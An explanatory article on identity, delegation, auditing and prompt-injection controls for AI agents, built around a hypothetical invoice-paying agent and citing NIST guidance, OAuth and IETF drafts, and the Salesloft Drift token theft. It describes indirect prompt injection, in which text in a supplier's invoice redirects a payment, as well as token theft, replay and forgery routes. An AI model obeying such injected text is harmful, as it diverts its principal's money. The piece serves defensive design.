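# Authentication, authorization, auditing, non-repudiation and prompt-injection mitigation for software agents

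## Separate questions about one action

A software agent is a program that takes instructions, gathers more information and acts through other systems with limited human supervision. In current products, a language model usually chooses the agent's actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, write code and make payments. After any of these actions, staff may need to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. They may also need to know what happened, whether anyone could credibly deny it later, and whose instructions the agent was following.

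Computer security treats the following as separate questions with separate controls: authentication, authorization, auditing, non-repudiation and, for agents that run on language models, prompt-injection mitigation. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, every log entry for a payment can identify the right agent even if nobody permitted the payment.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the kind of system at issue, which takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context, processes the results, may then act, and returns a response. NIST's project excludes language models that work only from their training data, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents for a model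 to answer from. Neither design, by itself, changes anything in another system.

### From a request to a payment

At a hypothetical company, a payment agent is allowed to pay approved invoices of up to $5,000 each, with a total limit of $20,000 a day. Dana, an accounts clerk, asks the agent to pay approved invoice 1047 for $4,800. Dana is the agent's principal, meaning the person, organization or system it acts for.

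The agent has two parts, a language model and an ordinary application around it, and the model has no direct contact with the company's systems. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, puts it in one line: "The model never runs anything on its own." What the model produces is a tool call, a structured request to read or change something in another system. For Dana's invoice the sequence runs roughly like this:

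1. The application sends the model Dana's message, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model returns a tool call to look up invoice 1047.
3. The application queries the invoice system and sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
4. The model returns a second tool call, to pay $4,800 to the supplier's account.
5. The application passes this call to the payment system, which accepts or refuses it and, if it accepts, instructs the bank.
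6. The application sends the outcome to the model, the model returns an ordinary sentence instead of another tool call, and Dana reads that the agent has paid the invoice.

After the third step, the conversation contains both Dana's request and the text of an invoice that a supplier wrote.

Applications and outside systems often communicate through a shared message format, and Booth and colleagues single out the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the July 2026 version has no opening handshake and no session, so each request carries its own description of the client that sent it. The sample request gives the tool's name, its arguments, and a client called "my-app", version 1.0. Any program could write the same description, which is one reason a receiving system needs some further check on who is calling. The new version also fixes the names of certain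 tracing fields, which Model Context Protocol says allows a single trace to follow a call from the host application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next. Such a trace shows the route of Dana's payment, but not whether anybody had permitted it.

### The controls and what each leaves open

Authentication is checking that a caller has the identity it claims. The caller presents either a credential (a secret, key or certificate that proves an identity) or a token (a short data record that a trusted server has issued). Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief's call looks the same as the owner's.

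Authorization is deciding whether an identified caller may take a given action on a given resource. The usual aim is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Delegation links authentication to authorization by passing part of a principal's authority to an agent while keeping both identities visible. Without delegation, the payment system could verify that the payment agent was calling but could not connect the call with Dana.

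Auditing is recording actions and examining the records to establish what happened. When several systems keep independent records of one action, someone has to reconcile them by matching the records and explaining every difference. Non-repudiation means having evidence that a third party can check and that prevents someone from credibly denying their action or approval.

Prompt injection is text that reaches a language model and makes it follow instructions its principal did not give. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data the agent reads, as it could in the supplier's invoice. Mitigation is anything that makes such text less likely to work or limits the damage when it does.

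| Control | Question | Takes in | Produces | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Which agent is calling? | A credential or token | A checked identity for this call | That the agent may make this payment |
| Delegation | For whom is the agent acting? | Both identities and the authority Dana passes on | A checkable link between Dana and the agent | That Dana wanted this particular payment |
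| Authorization | May this caller do this, to this resource? | The identities, the requested action and the rules | "Permit" or "deny" | That the payment is sensible, or that the facts behind it still hold |
| Auditing | What happened? | Records from the agent, the payment system and the bank | An account of events, with any mismatches | Anything that no system recorded |
| Non-repudiation | Can anyone credibly deny the action or approval? | A signature or similar evidence, and a means of checking it | Proof that an outsider can test | That the signer understood what they were signing |
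| Prompt-injection mitigation | Whose instructions is the agent following? | The text that reaches the model, its source, and the tool calls that result | Fewer successful injections and less damage from the rest | That no injected text got through |

The International Telecommunication Union's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991) states some of these limits explicitly. Checking the identity of the other party gives confidence "at the time of usage only", and confirming the source of a message does not protect against someone duplicating or altering it. A payment order that came from the agent could therefore arrive twice.

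### Where the division comes from

The grouping of authentication, authorization and auditing is the work of the computer scientist Butler Lampson, and part of it is older than computers. As Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, observed, accountants already had much the same tools under other names. Technologists' authentication was the accountants' individual accountability. Authorization was a broader term for their separation of duty, the rule that an important operation needs two people. Lampson's example was a purchasing system with three steps: ordering, receiving and payment. Someone signs off each step, nobody may sign off two, and a check goes out only for the amount of an order that the firm has both approved and received. Dana's company has handed the last of those steps to an agent. (The 1990 list had a fourth item, recovery, under which the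 draft has only the note "Need words here.")

In 2004 Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, called the remaining three the gold standard, since all of them begin with Au. They belong to a simple model in which a guard stands in front of each resource. The guard identifies the source of a request, looks up what that source may do to the object, and lets the request through or refuses it. Designers now often split the guard in two: a policy decision point answers "permit" or "deny", and a policy enforcement point carries the answer out. The rules themselves have a fixed grammar, in which a principal may perform an operation on an object. One sample rule from Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, lets Jones pay invoice 432 on account Q34. Put the payment agent in Jones's place and the rule is almost Dana's case. ("Principal" is wider in Lampson's usage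 and takes in any source of a request, the agent included.)

Lampson described delegation with a relation called "speaks for", which always applies to a specified subject. If the payment agent speaks for Dana about approved invoices up to $5,000, Dana takes responsibility for whatever the agent requests about those invoices, but not for its other requests.

Auditing in this model covers the guard's decisions, so that people can later work out what happened and why. A "permit" in the guard's log doesn't prove that the payment system then acted correctly, and Lampson warns that a faulty object leaves the system insecure despite the guard. *Architecting a secure system*, a set of MIT course notes, still teaches the three steps. It justifies auditing, the last step, on the grounds that a host will often allow requests it should have refused and that auditing limits the damage.

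Non-repudiation has a different origin, in work on signatures. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which proposed public-key cryptography, described a "threat of dispute" between a stockbroker and a client. A dishonest broker might forge the client's orders to cover up unauthorized trades, or the client might disown a genuine order that was about to lose money. A shared secret key lets the broker check that an order is genuine, but it cannot settle a dispute, because the broker could have used the same key to forge the order. Diffie and Hellman wanted a message that anyone could check but only one person could have produced.

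Later writers classified non-repudiation differently. Lampson in 1990 called it an "aggressive form of authentication" and compared it to notarizing a signature. The ITU document of 1991 lists it as a separate service that gives the recipient proof of origin and the sender proof of delivery. ITU has also applied it to electronic transactions, where neither the sender nor the receiver of transaction data should be able to deny their part. Listing it separately seems better for agents, because the payment system checks authentication at the moment of the call, but non-repudiation has to satisfy an outsider, perhaps months later, who has no particular reason to trust the company's own logs.

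None of these schemes includes prompt injection, although Lampson's 2004 paper describes something similar. One of the three threats it lists is a careless or hostile party "giving bad instructions to good but gullible programs", and these instructions can pass through several gullible programs in a row. A related failure is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf.

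### Why agents strain it

A rule that Jones may pay invoice 432 assumes that someone could specify in advance what Jones would need to do, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that agents with broad instructions may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Lampson had already observed that people complain at once when they have too little access, while excess access goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack. Granting agents generous access is therefore risky, because an agent looking for a way to finish its task might find on the first day the excess access that a human clerk may never discover.

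The payment agent's speed makes this worse. Before Dana had read the first confirmation, it could make four payments of $4,800, a total of $19,200, without exceeding its daily limit. The company could require her to approve every step, but NIST expects people who get many such requests to start clicking "allow" by reflex.

Another question is what text led the agent to act. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that conventional programs follow fixed paths through their code, whereas the natural language an agent takes in shapes its behavior. Suppose a sentence in a supplier's invoice prompts a payment. The request comes from the right agent, under a valid delegation, for an amount within the limit, so a guard that checks only those things will let it through.

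How much of this is new is debatable. NIST regards many of the weaknesses as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. The OpenID Foundation is more concerned about the old habit of sharing credentials, with people giving agents their own passwords, keys and tokens, than about any new exploit. It has no count of how often this happens, but members of its working group have seen specific cases. Private equity firms have assistants that read email under a partner's login, and insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Nobody can tell the person from the agent in those logs, so nobody can establish even who acted. Giving each agent its own identity would fix that, and identity systems already have most of the features needed. It would do very little against a prompt injection inside an invoice, the kind of problem that older controls address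 least.

### How the payment can go wrong

Suppose the payment system's log has an entry for invoice 1047 that names the payment agent, and the entry is correct, because the agent did make the call. Any of the following could still be true:

- Somebody other than Dana asked for the payment, and the log has no field for the person behind the agent.
- Nobody had approved invoice 1047.
- The agent paid the invoice twice, $9,600 in all, with each payment under the $5,000 limit.
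- A manager withdrew the approval after the agent had read it and before the agent paid.
- The log has a payment of $4,800 and the bank has no transfer to match it.
- Dana denies having asked for the payment, and the company has no evidence that an outsider could check.
- Dana clicked "approve" on a screen that did not show where the money was going.
- A line of text in the invoice told the agent to pay into a different account, and it did.

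## Authenticating the agent

Before the payment system can check that the payment agent is calling, the company has to decide what the name "payment agent" refers to. Suppose three copies of the agent are running on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, and on Wednesday the company switches it to a newer language model. Whether Thursday's caller is the same agent depends on what the identifier names:

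- **A running process.** Each copy has its own identifier and gets a new one whenever it restarts. Staff can trace a payment to one copy, but have to look up what that copy was for.
- **A deployed configuration**, meaning the application's code, instructions and tools. All three copies share the identifier, which changes on Tuesday.
- **A model version.** The identifier changes on Wednesday, and every other agent that uses the same model shares it.
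- **An owner**, such as the finance department. The identifier stays the same all week and also covers every other agent the department runs.

Access rules need an identifier more stable than a process number, because a rule about what the payment agent may do must still apply after the agent restarts. A practical compromise is to give the deployed agent one lasting name and record the process, configuration and model version beside it, since the company will probably want all four in its records. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of whoever operates it.

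An agent's credential can expire sooner than its name. For example, the payment agent could keep its name for years and prove it with a new certificate every hour. The company could also start a separate agent for invoice 1047 and shut it down after the payment, and the agent's identifier might then expire with the task. A thief would gain little by stealing that agent's credential, but the company would need a record linking thousands of expired names to a configuration and an owner. Short-lived agents are already common, and NIST observes that not everyone who runs them realizes their credentials should be equally short-lived.

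### Identifying a program from the outside

A program that uses a secret to prove its identity must first obtain that secret, and developers often paste it into a configuration file. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard for naming and authenticating software, provides a way to avoid this. SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, inspects a workload (a running piece of software) from the outside before giving it an identity. Engineers call this inspection attestation.

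For the payment agent, the process would be:

1. An administrator registers a rule. Any process that runs from the payment agent's software package, under a particular service account, may have the name "payment-agent" within the company's domain.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider. (SPIRE's name for this helper is also "agent", although it has nothing to do with language models.)
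3. The payment agent's application asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is asking, then looks up the process's account and software package.
4. If these match the rule, the helper creates a key pair: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. The SPIRE server signs a certificate containing the agent's name, the public key and an expiry time, by default an hour away.
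5. The application connects to the payment system, sends the certificate and uses the private key to sign data specific to that connection. The payment system checks both signatures and the expiry time.
6. The helper supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire.

A thief who copies only the certificate cannot authenticate with it, because step 5 also requires the private key. SPIFFE's second kind of identity document, a signed token, works for anyone who holds it.

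Attestation is only as specific as the administrator's rule. If the rule specifies only the service account, any program running under that account can claim the agent's identity. Two agents inside one process share an identity. SPIRE inspects the application, so its certificate provides no evidence about a language model running on an outside provider's computers.

### Keys and tokens that work for anyone

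A static API key is a long string that a service issues once and a program sends with every request. NIST says these keys are popular partly because they are often the fastest way to get an agent working. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, and it typically gives access to the whole service rather than one function. People also leave such keys in configuration files and logs.

Access tokens allow finer control. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for them, an authorization server issues the token and other services accept it. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), lists what a signed token should contain, including its issuer, the person or program it describes, the service it is meant for (its audience), its period of validity, and a unique identifier. The payment system can therefore refuse a token that has expired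 or that the server issued for the company's calendar. But an ordinary bearer token that passes these checks will still work for someone who found it in a log.

A sender-constrained token works only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key. The proof can be part of the encrypted connection, as in step 5 above, or be sent with each request.

### Demonstrating Proof of Possession

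*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9449, specifies a way to attach proof of key possession to each request. The agent's application first creates a key pair. When it requests a token from the authorization server, it includes a DPoP proof, a small record that contains the public key and is signed with the private key. The server then links the new token to the public key.

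The application then makes a fresh proof for every request it sends with the token. When the agent pays invoice 1047, the application signs:

- the type of web request, here one that submits data
- the address of the payment service
- the time at which it made the proof
- an identifier unique to this proof
- a hash of the access token, meaning a short fingerprint computed from it
- a nonce, an unpredictable value from the payment system, if the payment system has supplied one.

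Fett and colleagues require the receiver to make twelve checks, about half of them on the proof's format. The payment system must also confirm that the signature is valid, the request type and address in the proof match the actual request, and the proof is recent. Any nonce must be the one it supplied. The hash must match the token, and the key in the proof must be the one that the authorization server linked to the token. A thief with a stolen token could make a correctly formed proof with a new key pair, but the payment system would refuse the request at this last check.

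How much DPoP helps depends on what else the thief has:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The access token, from a log or a hostile service | Nothing with the token alone |
| The token and a proof the agent has already used | Repeat the same type of request at the same address until the proof is too old, unless the server remembers proof identifiers |
| The token and a batch of proofs dated in the future | Use them until the token expires, unless the server requires nonces |
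| The token and the private key | Make any request the token allows while it is valid |
| Control of the agent's application | Make requests while the application is online, even if nobody can copy the key |

Insiders can also misuse future-dated proofs. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. Nonces prevent this because the employee can't predict them. Remembering every proof identifier gives strong protection against repeated proofs, but may be impractical where several servers answer at one address and share no memory.

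The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which is a bigger problem for payments because the body normally holds the amount and the destination account. Someone who can alter the request in transit could redirect Dana's $4,800 without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. Developers can add signed fields to the proof, and probably should for a payment agent.

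DPoP is also "not a client authentication method", according to the standard. It shows that the caller holds the key linked to the token, but it doesn't identify the key's owner. The payment agent could identify itself by presenting its SPIFFE certificate when it asks the authorization server for a token.

### Issuing, rotating and revoking keys

All of these tokens depend on the authorization server's signing key. Anyone who steals that key can forge a token for any agent and link it to their own key pair, so DPoP would not stop them. Intruders known as Storm-0558 attacked Microsoft's email service in a similar way, using a stolen signing key for consumer accounts to forge tokens for business accounts. The service accepted the tokens because of a validation failure, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The intruders took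 more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency.

On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the final version of IR 8587, its guidance on protecting tokens. In its August blog post on agents, NIST had still called the document a draft. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance jointly, after nearly 250 public comments on the draft.

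The final version gives cloud providers more freedom over how they store signing keys. The draft required high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage, to use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and signs with them. Providers must still isolate the signing operation, but Biometric Update notes that they may now use a protected area of an ordinary processor or a remote signing service.

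The limits on how long a provider may use a signing key changed too. The draft recommended at most 30 days for a key that serves several cloud customers, three months for a key that serves one, and a year for a system on the organization's own premises. In the final version, organizations set and document a period based on risk. The recommended maximum is 90 days for high-impact systems and less than a year for the rest.

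To replace a signing key without interruption, the authorization server introduces the new key before the old one expires, and services accept both for a while. The server then removes the old public key from its published list, and the organization destroys every copy of the old private key, including backups. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the guidance, put protecting signing keys first in his advice and included destroying retired ones. Attacks with a stolen signing key are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate.

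Revoking a token can be harder than replacing a key, because many services check a token's signature themselves without contacting the issuer, and so may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. Short lifetimes limit the damage. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that the final recommendations keep the draft's one-hour limit on tokens. Under that limit, if Dana's company cut off the payment agent at 10:00, a token issued at 9:59 might still work at 10:58.

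To avoid a new login every hour, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived token that the application exchanges for new access tokens. The server can stop an agent by refusing the exchange, but a thief who steals the refresh token can also use it to get new access tokens. For refresh tokens held by software, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommended device registration and a way to detect theft, plus proof of possession where possible. They also suggested single-use access tokens for high-risk applications, which would suit payments.

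The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), NIST tells organizations to protect agents' tokens like other tokens, but leaves the wider problems of agent identity to future standards.

### When the agent uses Dana's identity

If Dana gives the agent her own password, the payment system will verify it correctly and record Dana as the payer. This is the same problem that the OpenID Foundation described with shared logins. The agent also gains every permission Dana has, and the company cannot lock it out without changing Dana's password.

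An agent can take on a user's identity without being given a password. When a user starts an agent on a laptop, the operating system by default runs it under the user's account, with access to their files, saved keys and perhaps the sites where they are logged in. An attestation rule based only on the account can't distinguish the agent from the user's other programs. NIST adds that local agents make it hard to keep a central register of agents and encourage people to store static credentials in files. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the same machine, limits what it can reach. For reliable attribution, the agent also needs its own credential, and any token it uses on the user's behalf should name both the user and the agent.

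Agents may also ask for passwords. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which could send Dana a request for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that such a request could ask for her login details, though the protocol's documentation advises against this.

Companies have less control over the agents that their customers bring. A shop may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that would link agents to their users' identities, but the work is at an early stage. NIST reports broad agreement that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

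### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to systematically export large volumes of data from hundreds of companies' customer records in Salesforce. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce and other services. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the campaign, found that it began as early as August 8 and lasted until at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

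Salesloft confirmed that the intruders had been in its development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Beyond Salesforce, the intruders also used stolen tokens on August 9 to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift, according to the security company Wiz. ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* quotes Google's investigators, who believed that the intruders' main aim was to collect more credentials.

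The intruders sent Salesforce valid tokens that it had reason to associate with Drift, so they didn't need to forge a token or deceive Drift's language model. In a log that identified callers only by their tokens, the intruders' requests would have appeared to come from Drift.

Shorter token lifetimes alone would probably not have stopped the campaign. It lasted at least ten days, much longer than a one-hour access token, but The Hacker News reports that the intruders also had refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens. Proof of possession would have made the stolen tokens useless without the matching private keys, but it might still have failed if Salesloft had kept those keys where the intruders could copy or use them. In response, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group advised organizations to replace the credentials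 of every application they had connected to Drift.

### The same key after the agent has changed

Even if no credentials have been stolen, a valid proof shows only that the caller controls the right key. A payment agent whose instructions and model have changed can still present the same kind of certificate under the same name.

The administrator could catch some of these changes with a stricter attestation rule that gives the name only to one exact version of the agent's software package. If that package included the instructions, Tuesday's edit would break the match, and the agent would get no new certificate until someone updated the rule. But the rule would miss a change of model, because an outside provider can replace the model without altering anything on the company's machines. It would also miss changes to the text the model works from, which changes with every tool call after SPIRE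 has inspected the application.

If a line in a supplier's invoice causes the agent to redirect a payment, the application still signs a DPoP proof for that tool call with the agent's key, and the proof passes all twelve checks.

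## Delegation from a person to an agent

A proof made with the agent's key contains nothing about Dana, so the company needs another way to connect the agent's call with her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to do this, impersonation and delegation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

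Under impersonation, the payment system receives a token that identifies only Dana, so it cannot distinguish the agent's call from one made by Dana herself. Under delegation, the token identifies both Dana and the payment agent, and it shows that the agent is acting for her.

Impersonation with a token is safer than sharing a password, because the token can be limited to one service, a few minutes or a single use. Impersonation may also be the only option with an older payment system that recognizes only human users. But suppose Dana is allowed to pay invoices of up to $10,000, while the agent's limit is $5,000. Under impersonation, as with a shared password, the payment system would apply Dana's limit to the agent and couldn't block either of them without blocking the other.

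Some agents don't act on behalf of a particular person. If the payment agent pays the electricity bill every month without anyone asking, it can get a token under its own identity that names no one else.

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose Dana gives her instruction through the company's chat application, where she is already logged in. The chat application passes her message to the payment agent, along with a token that identifies her. The agent's application then exchanges that token for one that works at the payment system:

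1. The application sends the authorization server two tokens. Dana's is the subject token, and the one that identifies the payment agent is the actor token. The application asks for a new token that will let it create payments at the payment system.
2. The authorization server authenticates the application. Jones and colleagues leave the method to each organization, but note that without this step anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for others.
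3. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include an optional field, `may_act`, that names who may do so.
4. The server issues the new token. If it grants a different set of permissions from the one requested, it has to tell the application.
5. The application sends the new token to the payment system with its request to pay invoice 1047.

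The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | Dana, for whom the agent is acting |
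| `act` (actor) | The payment agent, which is using the token |
| `aud` (audience) | The payment system, the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The permission granted, here to create payments |
| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970; here 10:05 UTC on October 7, 2026 |

The token contains no reference to invoice 1047 or $4,800. Until 10:05 the agent could use it to request any payment, so the payment system would need its own rules to decide which ones to allow.

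If the application leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the application includes it, the authorization server may issue a new token that doesn't identify the agent. Engineers who want delegation therefore need to check whether the tokens their server issues identify the agent.

An agent can also easily request more access than it needs, because a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. For example, if an agent needs to read invoices and write payments, and requests "read" and "write" at both the invoice system and the payment system, its request also includes permission to change invoices.

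The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company revokes Dana's original token at 10:01, the agent's token will normally keep working until 10:05, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation.

### When the agent calls another agent

Before paying, the payment agent might call a second agent, the lookup agent, to compare the account number on the invoice with the company's supplier register. The payment agent sends it a token obtained for that purpose. The lookup agent exchanges this token for one that works at the register:

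```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

Dana is still the subject. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor (the lookup agent), and the inner one identifies the agent that came before it. A third agent would add another layer on the outside.

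The inner layers do not affect access. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". If the company has barred the payment agent from the supplier register after an incident, the register still must not refuse the token above merely because the payment agent appears in the token's history. To block this indirect access, the authorization server would have to act one step earlier, while the payment agent is still the current actor, and refuse it a token to send to the lookup agent.

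The specification doesn't explain this rule, but one plausible reason is that the authorization server has just checked the lookup agent's token, whereas it copied the payment agent's entry from an older one. The payment agent never signed that entry. The history also depends on how the server handles it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. A server could drop the payment agent from the record, and investigators would see only Dana and the lookup agent.

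### Narrowing authority at each hop

Attenuation means that each hop in a chain may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Let P₀ be the set of all requests that Dana may make, P₁ the set that the payment agent may make for her, and P₂ the set that the lookup agent may make. The chain attenuates if

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

and a longer chain must meet the same condition, Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ, at every hop. Counting individual requests takes care of spending limits, since every payment that is allowed under a $5,000 limit is also allowed under a $10,000 one.

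| Party | A chain that satisfies the condition | A chain that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Read invoices; read and change supplier records; pay up to $10,000 | The same |
| Payment agent | Read invoices; read supplier records; pay up to $5,000 | The same |
| Lookup agent | Read supplier records | Read and change supplier records |

In the second chain, the lookup agent can change supplier records, which the payment agent could not. An authorization server that compared the lookup agent's permissions only with Dana's would miss this, because Dana is allowed to change those records. The lookup agent could then replace a supplier's account number with a thief's. The payment agent would find that the invoice and the register disagreed, unless the thief had also sent the invoice, in which case they would match.

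RFC 8693 doesn't impose the subset condition. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leave the decision to the authorization server's policy.

Agents can together exceed a total limit even when each delegation passes on no more authority than the delegator has. If the payment agent gave three other agents its full daily limit of $20,000, each would have no more authority than the payment agent, but together they could spend $60,000. To enforce the total, some system has to keep a shared count of their spending.

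### What the newer proposals add

Most work on these gaps is in Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Anyone can submit a draft, and an IETF working group may adopt it, but even an adopted draft isn't yet a standard.

**Transaction Tokens** add the details of a single transaction. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses systems in which one outside request often sets off calls between many internal services. When the payment agent's request arrives, the company's gateway would exchange the agent's access token for a transaction token that lasts minutes at most. This token could contain Dana's identity, a unique transaction number, invoice 1047, the $4,800 amount and the destination account. The ledger and the service that contacts the bank would receive the same signed token, so either could detect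 that someone had changed the amount along the way.

The draft also contains the subset rule that RFC 8693 lacks. The service that issues transaction tokens must not grant a wider scope than the original token had, and must refuse a request if it can't determine that scope. A replacement token may narrow the permitted actions but not expand them. However, a transaction token may outlast the token it came from if the issuer's policy allows it.

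A thief can still replay a transaction token while it is valid, unless each service records the transaction numbers it has already processed. The signature also preserves any mistake in the request, so if the agent asks to pay the wrong account, every internal service may receive an authentic record naming that account. The token works only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies, so the company couldn't send it to an outside bank.

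**The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant** is for access across company boundaries. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the signed token format in the examples above.) Suppose the payment agent needs a contract from an outside document service, which Dana logs in to through her company's single sign-on. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the agent's application exchanges Dana's login token for a signed grant addressed to the document service's authorization server. That server checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues its own access token. Dana sees no separate approval screen. The company's identity provider can refuse the connection, whereas an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications wouldn't be visible to it.

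The grant identifies Dana and the application, but Parecki and colleagues don't specify how to identify an agent as the actor. A request may include an actor token, but the draft has no rules for processing it. They warn that an application could combine a genuine token for Dana with an unrelated actor's token, overstating what that actor may do. If the document service has to call another service with a different authorization server, it can't reuse the grant there.

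**Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE)**, an IETF working group, standardizes how running software identifies itself across different systems. SPIFFE names are one kind of WIMSE identifier. One of the group's methods signs a fingerprint of the request's body, and standard DPoP proofs don't cover the body. WIMSE credentials identify the calling agent, but the company still needs OAuth or something similar to show that the agent is acting for Dana.

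*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as another piece of running software and argues that existing standards cover most of what it needs. Dana would log in to the authorization server and approve the agent's access in her browser. The agent's application would then authenticate with its own credential to collect the token. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal them. A tool that needs to call another service should exchange the token it received for a new one instead of forwarding it.

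In the tokens they describe, Dana is the subject, but the agent is named in the `client_id` field, not in `act`. A payment system that looked for the agent only in `act` would miss it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name actors in grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, with labels for the type of actor.

Other individual drafts address narrower problems. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether they only declare it or also verify it. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds token fields for the agent and for the person or system that set it to work. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) deals with platforms that host many agents for each customer. An authorization server would decide once to trust the platform's issuer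 for a given customer, who could then create agents without registering each one. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) discusses how WIMSE could give AI agents independent identities.

| Draft | Main addition | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues, Transaction Tokens | Signed details of one transaction | Version 11, July 30, 2026. The working group had reached consensus and the draft was awaiting a write-up before review by the IETF's steering group |
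| Parecki and colleagues, Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access across companies through a shared login provider | Working-group draft, version 4, May 21, 2026; expires November 22 |
| WIMSE architecture | Common identities for running software | Working-group draft, version 8, July 6, 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues, agent authentication and authorization | A way to combine OAuth and WIMSE for agents | The WIMSE group adopted it, and by September 9, 2026 a successor, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, had replaced it |
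| McGuinness, actor profile | One way to name actors in different tokens | Individual draft, April 2026; expires November 1 |
| Raut, Transaction Tokens for agents | Agent and principal fields | Individual draft, May 2026; expires November 23 |
| Prasad and colleagues, actor chains | Rules for keeping and verifying the chain | Individual draft, June 15, 2026; expires December 17 |
| Carleton, workload grant | Trust in a platform instead of each agent | Individual draft, August 3, 2026; expires February 4, 2027 |
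| Ni and Liu, WIMSE for agents | Independent agent identities | Individual draft, February 28, 2026; listed expiry September 1 |

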